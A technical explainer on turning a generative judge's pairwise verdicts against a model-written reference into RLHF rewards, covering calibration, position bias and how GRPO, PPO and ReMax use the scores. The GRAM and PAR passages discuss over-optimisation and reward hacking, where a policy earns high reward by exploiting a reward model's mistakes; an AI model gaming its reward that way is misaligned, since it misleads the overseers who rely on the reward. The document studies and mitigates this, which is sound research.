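# Scoring a response against a model-written reference with a generative judge, and the effect on reward calibration

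## Generative judges and why they are given a reference response

A reward model rates a language model's responses. Developers use it late in training to improve those responses when they have no human to grade each one. A generative judge is a reward model that is itself a language model and gives its rating as text, often by stating which of two responses is better.

A generative judge that compares two responses needs a second response before it can score a single one. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical judge, whose prompt contains a user's input and two responses, with an instruction to return "A" if the first is better and "B" if the second is. But the training algorithm needs a reward for one response, such as a model's answer of "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?" *GRAM* therefore has a language model write a second response to the same question. The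 reward is the probability that the judge picks "Paris" over this reference response, averaged over both orders of presentation.

The judge compares the candidate, which is the response being evaluated, with a reference response, which many papers call an anchor. The policy is the model being trained. A preference probability is the probability the judge assigns to one response being better than the other. When it is used as the candidate's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is called a reference-based score.

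### Numbers and verdicts

The more traditional reward model has no second slot. Developers take a language model, remove the final layer that produces word probabilities, and attach one that produces a single number. A prompt and a response go in, and a score s comes out. The training data, however, are comparisons: for each prompt, a person has marked which of two responses is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the outcomes of contests, connects the two:

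P(a beats b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 0.73, and a lead of three points raises it to 0.95. Training makes the human choices as probable as possible under the model by minimising −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)). Afterwards, developers score each response with s alone, without comparing it to another.

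Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. The objective therefore doesn't set a common zero across prompts. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) say in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* that, as a result, such scores are often poorly calibrated across prompts and the training algorithm can respond wrongly to their size.

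A generative judge can learn from the same comparisons. Training raises the probability of the correct label, "A" or "B", as the next word after the prompt, and some judges write out their reasoning first. The *GRAM* experiments trained a generative judge and a number-output model on the same preference data, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The number-output model was more accurate on held-out comparisons from the training source (69.3% against 66.8%), but the judge was more accurate on unfamiliar material from RewardBench, a separate collection of comparisons (80.0% against 74.1%).

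A judge that ranks responses better does not necessarily provide better rewards for training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that generative judges were clearly better at ranking responses than models that output a number. They then used both kinds to train a policy, using a reference response to convert the judge's verdicts into rewards. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained on the judge's rewards scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, compared with 30.5% for the policy trained on the number-output model's rewards. With 8-billion-parameter models, the scores were 35.8% and 33.2%. The researchers attribute the limited gain to the conversion from verdict to number.

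### Scoring alone or by comparison

A judge that writes text can score a response without comparing it to another. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward models by what they output (a number, a written critique, or both) and, separately, by whether they score each response individually or pick the best of several. The paper's own model writes critiques and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. It can rate a single response, which is hard for a model built to compare pairs. The need for a reference therefore comes from the pairwise format, not from generating text.

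One reason to keep the pairwise format is that absolute scores tend to bunch together. *QUEST* (2026), a project that trains agents to write research reports, first had a judge mark each criterion as unmet, partly met or met. The total was near the maximum in about half of all cases, possibly because a judge with no baseline tends to be generous, so good and poor reports received similar scores. *QUEST* then had a stronger "teacher" model write a report for each query and scored the candidate 0, 0.5 or 1 for a loss, tie or win against it. The candidate lost nearly every time, and the scores fell toward zero. Comparisons are more informative when the reference and the candidate are closer in quality.

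For some tasks, an absolute scale is of doubtful use. In role-playing, for example, it is hard to define what a score of 7 means but easier to decide which of two replies fits the part better (*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, 2026). *MatrixReward* (2026) prompts the judge to choose the better response on one named dimension and ignore everything else. Human scores for individual responses also cost more to collect at scale than human choices between two, as Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRPM*.

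A pairwise judge could compare the candidates with one another instead of with a separate reference, but this requires many more judgments. Comparing every pair among n candidates takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, which is 28 for eight candidates and 2,016 for sixty-four. With one common reference, sixty-four candidates need about sixty-four judgments, or twice that if the judge sees both orders. Song and colleagues caution that earlier work that reduced the number of comparisons this way did not explicitly measure how much performance might be lost.

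### Where the score goes

The simplest use is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. A model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In the *GRAM* experiments, n went as high as 244. Wang and colleagues picked one of the responses at random as the reference, scored the others against it, and gave the reference itself 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters here.

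Reinforcement learning requires more of the scores, because they determine how far the policy changes. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The central quantity in PPO is the advantage, which is roughly how much better an action turned out than expected. A language model's actions are the words, or pieces of words, that it writes. Training makes those with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round of updates. The expectation comes from a second network, the value model, which is trained alongside the policy.

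Developers who apply PPO to language models usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model normally taken before reinforcement learning. The reference policy is not the same as the reference response, which is a piece of text that it may or may not have written.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does away with the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and costly to run. The policy instead writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, sixty-four in the original experiments, and the group supplies the expectation. If the i-th response has reward r_i, its advantage is

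A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Take four candidates with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four candidates with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 receive exactly the same advantages. GRPO thus ignores the general level of a prompt's scores and magnifies small differences, whether they reflect quality or noise in the judge. If all the scores are equal, there is no signal at all.

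### Opponent or answer key

The literature uses the word "reference" for two different things. A reference can be a competing response, which the judge compares with the candidate to decide whether the candidate is better, or an answer key, which the judge uses to decide whether the candidate agrees with it.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, describe tasks at both ends of this range. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, the reward is 1 if the candidate's answer is equivalent to that solution and −1 otherwise. Creative writing has no such solution, so their judge compares each candidate with another response drawn at random from the same group of policy outputs, and the reward depends on whether the candidate wins.

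A reference can serve as an answer key or as an opponent, and the judge's instructions are a better guide to its role than the label a paper gives it. Jia and colleagues call their comparisons "reference-free" because they involve no outside text, although one response in the group acts as a reference. Xu and colleagues call their reference the "ground truth", although it is sampled from a model and the policy's goal is to beat it. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge is told that the second response is a high-quality reference answer but that the candidate may be better, so the reference is an opponent. *EnGRICH* (2026) reproduces the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models, which instructs the judge to write its own answer first, compare both assistants' answers with it, and correct any mistakes.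 The judge's answer serves as an answer key, and the two assistants compete with each other.

Whether the judge treats the reference as an opponent or as an answer key matters most when the reference is wrong. A mistake makes an opponent easier to beat, which tends to raise the scores of all the candidates for that prompt together. If the reference is an answer key, a mistake can reverse the candidates' order, since a candidate that repeats the mistake agrees with the key and a correct one does not. An answer key also sets a ceiling, because no candidate can do better than agree with it.

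### What "the same model" can mean

Descriptions of these schemes often don't make clear which model writes the reference. The main text of *GRAM* attributes it to "the LLM", which in context could well mean the judge. In the appendix on reinforcement learning, however, the policy writes it by greedy decoding, taking the most probable word at each step.

At least three arrangements can go under the description "the same model":

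- The judge writes the reference, as in the Arena-Hard prompt.
- The policy writes the reference, so that candidate and reference have a common author. This may be the policy as it currently stands, as in *Writing-Zero*, or an earlier version of it. Xu and colleagues take theirs from the model that the policy started as.
- One model is both judge and policy, and grades its own work whoever wrote the reference.

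The judge and policy are also loosely related in the larger of the *RRC* experiments. Both started as LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and were then trained differently. Because they still have much of their learning in common, the judge may show self-preference, the tendency to rate its own text, or text like it, above its real quality. The two models may also share gaps in knowledge, and a judge that writes its own reference cannot be expected to catch the errors in it.

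### Three senses of calibration

Researchers call a score calibrated when it means what it should, but they have at least three meanings in mind.

The first concerns frequency. If the judge gives many candidates a score of 0.7 against their references, about 70% of them should be better than their references according to human readers or some other trusted standard. A judge's word probabilities do not guarantee this. Wang and colleagues report in *RRC* that when a judge reasons before its verdict, the probabilities often collapse toward 0 or 1. By the time the judge reaches the label, its reasoning has usually settled the verdict, so the probability reflects the judge's confidence in its conclusion rather than the chance that people would agree.

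In the second sense, equal scores mean equal quality across prompts. A reference-based score can satisfy the first sense but not this one. Suppose two responses to different prompts both have a true quality of 1 on a common scale, while the reference has quality 0 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. The Bradley–Terry formula gives scores of 0.73 and 0.27. Each score is the correct probability of beating the reference, but the two responses receive very different rewards despite being equally good. Xu and colleagues therefore want references of consistent quality across prompts.

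In the third sense, the difference between two scores should be proportional to the difference in quality. Wang and colleagues call this "margin awareness" in *RRC*, and distinguish it from "order preservation", the weaker requirement that the better response get the higher score. Even a perfectly accurate preference probability is not margin-aware, because σ is not linear. Against a reference of quality 0, raising a candidate's quality from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to its score, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

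Best-of-n sampling only needs the scores to put responses in the right order, so it requires none of the three. GRPO cancels any fixed amount added to all of one prompt's scores, which gives it some protection against failures of the second kind. It has no protection against the third kind, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation don't change the ratios between score gaps, and any distortion in those ratios carries over to the advantages.

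## Computing a score between zero and one

Wang and colleagues in *GRAM* compute a reference-based score from one extra response and two questions to the judge. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes a reference response to the user's input.
2. A program builds two prompts for the judge. Both contain the judging instructions and the user's input, but one shows the candidate first and the other shows the reference first.
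3. For each prompt, the judge computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program reads off the probability of the token that would mean a win for the candidate: "A" if the candidate came first, "B" if it came second.
4. The program averages the two probabilities.

As a formula:

r = [P(A | candidate first) + P(B | candidate second)] / 2

Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.80 when the candidate comes first, and gives "B" a probability of 0.60 when the candidate comes second. The score is the average, 0.70. The judge doesn't have to write anything, because the probabilities are available once it has processed each prompt.

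Wang and colleagues call this reward a "log-probability", but the formula averages two probabilities and takes no logarithm. The result therefore lies between 0 and 1, the range they give, whereas the logarithm of a probability is never positive (that of 0.70 is about −0.36). *GRAM-R²* (2025), a follow-up from an overlapping team, calls the same quantity an "average probability".

### What a score of 0.5 means

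Assume for now that "A" and "B" share all of the probability, so that P(A) + P(B) = 1 for any prompt. If the candidate is identical to the reference, swapping them changes nothing, and the judge sees the same prompt s twice. The score is then

[P(A | s) + P(B | s)] / 2 = 1/2

This holds even if the judge strongly favours the response in the first slot, since any probability added to "A" is taken from "B". It can fail with a single prompt, where a judge that gives 0.70 to the first of two identical responses would score a candidate at 0.70 against its own copy.

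A similar argument shows that two responses scored against each other always sum to 1. Call them a and b, and write P(A | a, b) for the probability of "A" when a comes first:

score of a against b = [P(A | a, b) + P(B | b, a)] / 2

score of b against a = [P(A | b, a) + P(B | a, b)] / 2

Each of the two prompts contributes one P(A) and one P(B) to the total, so the total is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. In the earlier example, the reference would score 0.30 against the candidate. The scale is symmetric around 0.5, which represents a tie. A judge can satisfy both identities without being accurate, for example by giving every response a 50% chance.

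In practice, a language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so some may go to a lower-case "a", a line break or the word "Response". If "A" and "B" together get only 0.90 in each prompt, a candidate identical to its reference scores 0.45, and the scores of two responses judged against each other sum to 0.90. The problem is worse if the missing probability varies between candidates, because two equally good candidates can then get different scores when one makes the judge more likely to open with some other word.

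The remedy is to use P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)] in place of P(A). This equals σ(Z_A − Z_B), where Z_A and Z_B are the judge's raw scores for the two tokens before it converts them to probabilities, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Wang and colleagues use this two-token form when they analyse the judge's training loss, but their scoring formula doesn't include the division. Training the judge to answer "A" or "B" should keep the lost probability small. The loss was a practical problem for one version of their judge, which was not trained on preference labels and did not reliably give one when instructed. They appended "#Preferred" to its prompt to force an answer.

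### Three references in one paper

The general definition in *GRAM* does not specify which model writes the reference. The experiments use three different references, only one of which is a response written to serve as a reference.

In pairwise tests, the benchmark supplies two responses, and each serves as the reference for the other. The response with the higher score wins. Both scores come from the same two prompts, so any probability the judge assigns to other tokens lowers the sum of the two scores without favouring either response.

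When a random member of a longer list serves as the reference, as in best-of-n sampling, it gets a fixed score of 0.5, which is what the formula would give it against itself. Other responses score above 0.5 if they beat the reference and below it if they lose. Lost probability matters here because it lowers every score except the fixed 0.5, so a response as good as the reference might score 0.45 and rank below it.

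*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also describes comparing a group of responses with one randomly chosen member, called the pivot, but gives the pivot the average of its own scores. This can rank the pivot incorrectly. Suppose three responses score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 against the pivot. The pivot's own scores are then 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.27, so it ranks below the response that scored 0.4, even though it beat that response. With a fixed score of 0.5, the pivot would rank above that response and below the other two.

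The judge can find the best response without computing scores. It compares the first response with the second, keeps the winner, compares that with the third, and so on through the list. Wang and colleagues mention this option, and Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) use such a search for their best-of-n experiments in *GRAM-R²*.

In PPO, the reference is the policy's greedy output. The notation in *GRAM* suggests that this means the policy as it stands during training, and Wang and colleagues confirm this in *RRC*, where they describe the same scheme as greedy decoding "from the current policy". The reference therefore changes as the policy is trained.

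### From score to training reward

In their PPO experiments, Wang and colleagues compute the policy's reward by multiplying the score by 10 and then subtracting the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The scaling factor widens the gap between a certain loss and a certain win from 1 point to 10, and it determines how much the score counts relative to the penalty.

The program also standardises the rewards. It keeps the previous 1,000 rewards in a queue, subtracts their mean from each new reward, and divides the result by their standard deviation. If the recent scores have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a score of 0.70 becomes 1 and a score of 0.40 becomes −1. A candidate that ties with its reference scores 0.50, which becomes −0.33. A tie therefore no longer has a fixed value, and it counts against the candidate whenever recent candidates have won more often than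 they lost.

Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they scale or standardise first. If they standardise first, the three rewards in the example become 10, −10 and −3.3. If they scale first, multiplying by 10 has no effect, because it also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by 10. Either way, the reward can be negative or greater than 1, so the range from 0 to 1 applies only to the judge's output.

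The queue mixes rewards from many prompts, so unlike GRPO's group mean, it doesn't correct for a prompt whose reference is unusually hard to beat.

### Handling the order of the two responses

Judges often favour a response because of its position, a tendency called position bias. In the opening example, the candidate's probability of winning fell from 0.80 to 0.60 when it was shown second. Developers have three main ways to deal with this: ask the judge in both orders, pick an order at random for each comparison, or choose one order for each prompt and use it for every candidate.

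A small model shows how they differ. The log-odds of a win are log[p / (1 − p)], where p is its probability, so that log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. Suppose that without position bias the judge would give three candidates log-odds of 0, 1 and 2 against the same reference, and that appearing first adds 1 to a response's log-odds. The candidates then receive these scores:

| | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
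|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Candidate first | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Candidate second | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average of both orders | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Asking in both orders keeps the tie at exactly 0.50 and ranks the candidates correctly, but it pulls the other scores slightly towards 0.50, and more so when the bias is large. If appearing first added 3 to the log-odds, the middle candidate would score 0.55 instead of 0.73. This happens because the method averages probabilities. Averaging the log-odds and converting the result to a probability would remove a constant bonus completely, since one order adds it and the other subtracts it. In the example with 0.80 and 0.60, this would give 0.71 instead of 0.70. Using both orders takes two judge calls per candidate, which adds a lot of compute if the judge reasons at length before each verdict.

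A random order needs only one call. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues randomly assign the two responses to the "A" and "B" slots in each comparison. Over many comparisons, a candidate's average score is the same as with both orders, but any single score depends partly on which order was drawn. In the table, the weakest candidate scores 0.73 if it comes first, and so does the strongest if it comes second. If GRPO had only these two scores, it would treat the candidates as equal. Comparing each candidate with several references helps because the effect of order tends to average out.

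Fixing one order per prompt also needs only one call, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach. Position bias then helps or hurts every candidate in a GRPO group, and subtracting the group mean removes it completely only if it adds a constant to the score. In the table it adds a constant to the log-odds, so the gaps between scores also change. From weakest to strongest, they are 0.15 and 0.07 with the candidate first, but 0.23 and 0.23 with the candidate second. The ranking stays the same, but the relative sizes of the advantages change. The method also works poorly with a queue that mixes prompts. Two equally good candidates could score 0.73 on a prompt that puts candidates first and 0.27 on one that puts them second, and standardising over the queue would preserve that difference.

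In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed how order affects training. They trained an image generator with GRPO in groups of eight, using a judge to compare every pair of images within a group. When the judge compared each pair once, with the earlier sample first, it chose the first image 62.5% of the time. The average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image sampled to 0.376 for the last, although sampling order has nothing to do with quality. When the judge compared each pair in both orders and they summed the log-odds to decide the winner, the average reward was 0.50 at every position.

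They then measured how often a separate image-scoring model preferred the trained generator's images to the original generator's. The figure was 62.6% after training with one order and 63.2% with both orders when each answer counted as one vote. It rose to 66.4% when the sign of the summed log-odds determined the winner instead. Voting loses information when the two answers disagree, because the pair becomes a tie. This happened for 45% of the close pairs in one test set. Human raters' preference for the log-odds version was less clear. They chose its images over the voting version's 53.1% of the time, with a 95% interval from 49.4% to 56.9%. Using both orders raised the number of judge calls per group from 28 to 56.

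All three methods assume the bias is roughly constant. For example, if the first slot helps long responses more than short ones, swapping the order will not fully remove the bias.

### Other ways to turn a verdict into a number

A token probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can in principle separate a narrow win from a clear one. It loses much of this advantage when the judge reasons before answering, as the previous section described. *RRC* measured this in a judge that reasons about one response at a time. Only 11.7% of the judge's label probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9, with 42.3% below and 46.0% above.

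Dropping the reasoning to spread out the probabilities made little difference to the policies trained in *RRC*. With 3-billion-parameter judges, the AlpacaEval2 score rose from 31.4% to 32.4%, and with 8-billion-parameter judges it fell from 35.8% to 35.1%. Weaker judgments may have offset any gain in spread.

A yes/no verdict ignores the probability and gives the candidate 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It works with judges that reason and with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. Judging each pair in both orders adds a middle value of 0.5 for split decisions. But probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. In a GRPO group of eight where six candidates beat the reference, all six winners receive an advantage of 0.58 and both losers receive −1.73, however much the winners differ in quality. If all eight win, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal.

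In a graded verdict, the judge rates how much better one response is. *QUEST* has three levels (loss, tie and win), while Reflection AI uses five, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1. The judge can reason first and still express a moderate preference. But the score depends on how the judge interprets the labels and on the values developers assign to them. If the five levels become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, moving from a tie to a slight win raises the score by the same amount as moving from a slight win to a strong one, even though the two steps may not represent equal differences in quality.

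The judge can also compare a candidate with several opponents, and the score is the share it beats. A candidate that beats six of eight opponents scores 0.75, and the reward has nine possible values even though each verdict is only a yes or a no. The opponents can be separate references or the other candidates in the group. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes two versions, one that compares every pair of candidates and one that compares a single pivot candidate with each of the others. Both judge each pair in both orders, so eight candidates take 56 judgments in the first version and 14 in the second.

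In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues gave each method the same number of judge calls, because extra calls could explain any benefit from using more opponents. For the probability-based method, they combined repeated judgments either by averaging the probabilities, which led to an AlpacaEval2 score of 30.1%, or by majority vote, which led to 32.8%. Counting wins led to 36.4% with the other candidates as opponents and 35.8% with separate references. Majority voting also beat averaging on the other three benchmarks in the comparison, which suggests that the averaged probabilities were no more informative than the votes, despite being finer-grained.

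The higher scores for counting wins are harder to interpret because the experiment holds the number of calls constant but changes both the opponents and the formula. The probability-based method uses its extra calls to repeat the comparison with a single reference, while counting wins uses them to compare the response with new opponents. A cleaner test would average the judge's probabilities over the same eight opponents.

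### What GRAM's results show

Wang and colleagues designed GRAM to test a two-stage method of training judges. The first stage teaches the model to write pairs of responses to a prompt, which requires no preference labels. The second stage teaches it to pick the better response, with label smoothing to discourage overconfident answers. The plain generative baseline skips the first stage and the smoothing.

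On RewardBench, whose comparisons come from outside the training source, the 8-billion-parameter GRAM judge averaged 85.1% accuracy and the plain generative baseline averaged 80.0%. The 3-billion-parameter versions scored 83.6% and 78.8%. Wang and colleagues started both methods from the same model and used the same preference data, so the difference reflects the training method. The experiment used no model-written reference, because each response in a pair serves as the reference for the other.

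The judges' performance on newer tests depends heavily on their training data. *GRAM-R²* reports 69.9% for a 14-billion-parameter GRAM judge on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle differences. A plain generative judge with 8 billion parameters reached 79.2% after training on a much larger set of labelled comparisons. The two judges also started from different base models, so these results don't directly compare the training methods.

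*GRAM* reports a best-of-n experiment that tested whether the responses a judge picks are also good by another standard. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote between 1 and 244 responses to each AlpacaEval2 prompt, and each judge selected the one it rated best. Wang and colleagues then scored the selected responses with two other reward models, a proxy and an oracle. The proxy was trained on preferences from the same source as the judges' training data. The oracle was trained on AlpacaFarm, a separate dataset closer to the test prompts, and its scores stood in for true quality.

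If the proxy score rises while the oracle score falls, the selection is exploiting quirks of the training data, which is called over-optimisation. The baselines' oracle scores began to fall at the equivalent of choosing from about 54 responses, but GRAM mostly avoided this decline. The oracle is also a reward model, so this is evidence that GRAM agrees with a second set of learned preferences, and only indirect evidence that it agrees with people.

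In the PPO experiment, the policy was a LLaMA-3.1-8B model that the researchers had first trained on examples of good responses. Of the three experiments, only this one used a reference that a model wrote specifically to score a candidate. Under the baseline judges, the oracle score started to fall early in training while the proxy score kept rising, whereas both scores rose under GRAM.

The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the trained policies' answers with those of AlpacaEval's baseline system:

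| Policy | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 4.56% | 3.08% |
| PPO with the plain generative judge | 6.75% | 5.80% |
| PPO with GRAM | 12.63% | 11.12% |

The adjusted figures, which correct for such evaluators' preference for longer answers, show nearly the same gap. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone would produce an error of only about one percentage point. But the paper gives one figure per method, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

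The generative judges generally did better in PPO than the number-output models. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding "how much better than the reference output" a response is works better than rewarding its quality alone. Their experiment can't separate this from other explanations, because the generative judges also had a different architecture and training loss, and they generalised better to unfamiliar comparisons. One way to isolate the effect of the reference would be to give the number-output model the same greedy response and use σ(s(candidate) − s(reference)) as the reward.

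Another test would keep the GRAM judge unchanged and vary only the reference, for instance by using a sampled response instead of the greedy one, or a response from a stronger model. None of the additional tests in the paper's Appendix D does this. They remove parts of the two-stage training, where omitting the whole first stage lowers the RewardBench score by 3.9 points, and try different amounts and forms of label smoothing. The gain from 6.75% to 12.63% is therefore evidence for a better-trained judge, but it doesn't measure how much the reference contributes.

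## How the reference changes the reward signal

If a judge's verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, with s now standing for the quality of a response, the reference-based score is

r = σ(s(candidate) − s(reference))

Real judges are less consistent than the formula assumes. Wang and colleagues note in *RRC* that a generative judge can prefer response a to b, b to c, and c to a, which no set of quality scores can reproduce. But the formula shows how a reference changes the reward even when the judge is perfectly consistent.

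### Three candidates, three references

Take three candidates with quality −1, 0 and 1, and score them against references of different quality:

| Quality of the reference | Weakest candidate (−1) | Middle candidate (0) | Strongest candidate (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| +3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| −3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The three candidates rank in the same order in every row because σ is an increasing function and all three are compared with the same reference. The subtraction also cancels any part of the score that all responses to the prompt share, including the arbitrary zero point of a reward model that outputs a number.

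The reference does change the gaps between candidates' scores. The slope of σ, which is how fast the score rises with quality, equals r(1 − r). It peaks at 0.25 when the candidate and the reference are equally good, and drops to about 0.05 when the score is 0.05 or 0.95. The best and worst candidates' scores differ by 0.46 with the evenly matched reference but by only 0.10 with either of the others.

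The gaps also become uneven. Against the strong reference, the step from the weakest candidate to the middle one adds 0.03 and the step from the middle to the strongest adds 0.07. The weak reference reverses these figures. A strong reference mostly separates the best candidate from the rest, and a weak one mostly separates the worst.

### What standardising restores

When GRPO standardises the scores within the group, the three advantages with the evenly matched reference are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as the raw quality scores would give. With the strong reference they are −1.02, −0.33 and 1.36, and with the weak one −1.36, 0.33 and 1.02.

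Standardising the rewards puts them on the same scale under both references, but it doesn't correct the relative spacing between candidates. The middle candidate is exactly halfway between the other two in quality, yet its advantage is negative with the strong reference and positive with the weak one. GRPO would therefore make the same response less likely with the strong reference and more likely with the weak one.

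Standardising can also magnify noise. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.19 against the evenly matched reference and 0.04 against the strong one, so GRPO multiplies differences by about 5 with the evenly matched reference and 24 with the strong one. Suppose the judge scores the weakest candidate 0.02 too high and the middle one 0.02 too low. They then get 0.29 and 0.48 against the evenly matched reference, which is still the right order, but 0.04 and 0.03 against the strong reference, which puts the weakest candidate above the middle one.

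How much this matters depends on where the noise comes from. If the judge misjudges the quality of a response, σ compresses the error along with the real differences, and standardising enlarges both again. Rounding errors keep their size, so they do more harm when the scores are close together. Sampling error shrinks, but more slowly than the real differences. If the score is the share of wins in eight yes/no verdicts, the typical error is 0.16 against the evenly matched reference, a little below the spread of the true scores. Against the strong reference, the error is 0.08, which is twice the spread of the true scores for that reference.

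### PPO, GRPO and ReMax

Subtracting a reference's reward has no effect in GRPO, which already cancels any constant shared by all of a prompt's rewards. With a generative judge, the quality of the reference therefore affects GRPO only because σ is nonlinear.

PPO doesn't average rewards over a group of responses to the same prompt, so its value model has to learn, for example, that responses to one prompt typically earn about 12 points while responses to another earn about 2. Subtracting the reward of each prompt's reference removes much of this difference, so the value model has less to learn.

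In PPO, the reference also affects how strongly the policy learns from each prompt. When the range of scores shrinks from 0.46 to 0.10, the reward provides less than a quarter of the incentive to change the policy, but the penalty for drifting from the reference policy stays the same size. Unlike GRPO, PPO doesn't rescale rewards separately for each prompt, so prompts with evenly matched references tend to have the most influence.

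ReMax, a training method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a model-written reference but no judge to compare two texts. The policy samples one response and generates the reference by greedy decoding. A reward model scores both, and the difference s(sampled) − s(greedy) takes the place of the advantage, so ReMax needs no value model.

The subtraction doesn't change the average direction of training. On a given prompt the greedy response is the same whichever response the policy happens to sample, so its reward is a constant b. Subtracting b changes the average update by

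−b · Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = −b · ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes response y. The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. What changes is the variance: if the greedy response earns about as much as the policy's average response, updates vary less from sample to sample.

In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues conjecture that rewarding improvement over a reference works better than rewarding quality itself. They cite ReMax as support, saying that Li and colleagues found that such rewards make PPO training more stable. But ReMax has no value model, so it uses the reward of its greedy response as a baseline, which PPO's value model already provides, if imperfectly. ReMax also subtracts raw rewards, whereas the score in *GRAM* behaves like σ of the difference, and σ changes the goal of training.

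For example, if the reference has quality −1, a policy that always writes responses of quality 0 scores 0.73. A policy that writes responses of quality −3 half the time and 4 the other half has a higher average quality, 0.5, but a lower average score, 0.56. When the reference is easy to beat, the sigmoid lowers the score for bad responses more than it raises the score for exceptional ones. ReMax would favour the second policy.

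### Centring without a bound

Centring means subtracting a reference's reward, and bounding means limiting how large the reward can get. A reference-based score does both, but researchers have tested the two effects separately, using reward models that output a number.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, centred rewards without bounding them. Before PPO, they had the starting model write k responses to each prompt and scored these with the reward model. During training, they subtracted each prompt's mean score from the policy's reward on that prompt. They then compared the trained policy with one from ordinary PPO, using a separate reward model to choose the better response. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, the policy trained on centred rewards won 49.2% of comparisons with k = 1,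 52.4% with k = 3 and 54.4% with k = 5.

The test used 500 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. One reference gave no detectable gain, and five gave a small one. The win rate was between 51% and 52% on a set of safety dialogues, regardless of the number of references, but at least 74% on summaries of Reddit posts. Shen and colleagues also changed how they scaled the rewards, because they found that the usual division by a running standard deviation slowed learning. Centring may therefore not explain the whole gain.

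They also argue that centring gives less weight to prompts where the reward model is unreliable. Suppose true rewards are 0 or 1, and the model wrongly rewards 30% of bad responses and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. Good responses then average 0.8 and bad ones 0.3, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.5. However, the errors would shrink the gap by the same amount without a reference.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that centring alone made no difference to PPO. Theory predicts this if training reaches its optimum, because subtracting the same constant from every reward on a prompt doesn't change which policy is best. Any benefit has to come from easier learning during training, which depends on the value model and how the rewards are scaled.

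### Adding a bound

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used σ(s(candidate) − s(reference)) as the reward, with references that the starting model wrote. They call this method Preference as Reward (PAR). PAR gets the scores s from a model that outputs a number, so it shows what the reference and the sigmoid do without a generative judge.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. The reward model agreed with the preference labels only about 70% of the time, which left plenty of room for reward hacking, where a policy earns high rewards by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared each trained policy's AlpacaEval 2.0 answers with those of the starting model. These are the win rates after adjusting for length:

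| Reward used in PPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred reward | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to 0–1 with a running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred reward (PAR) | 70.8% |

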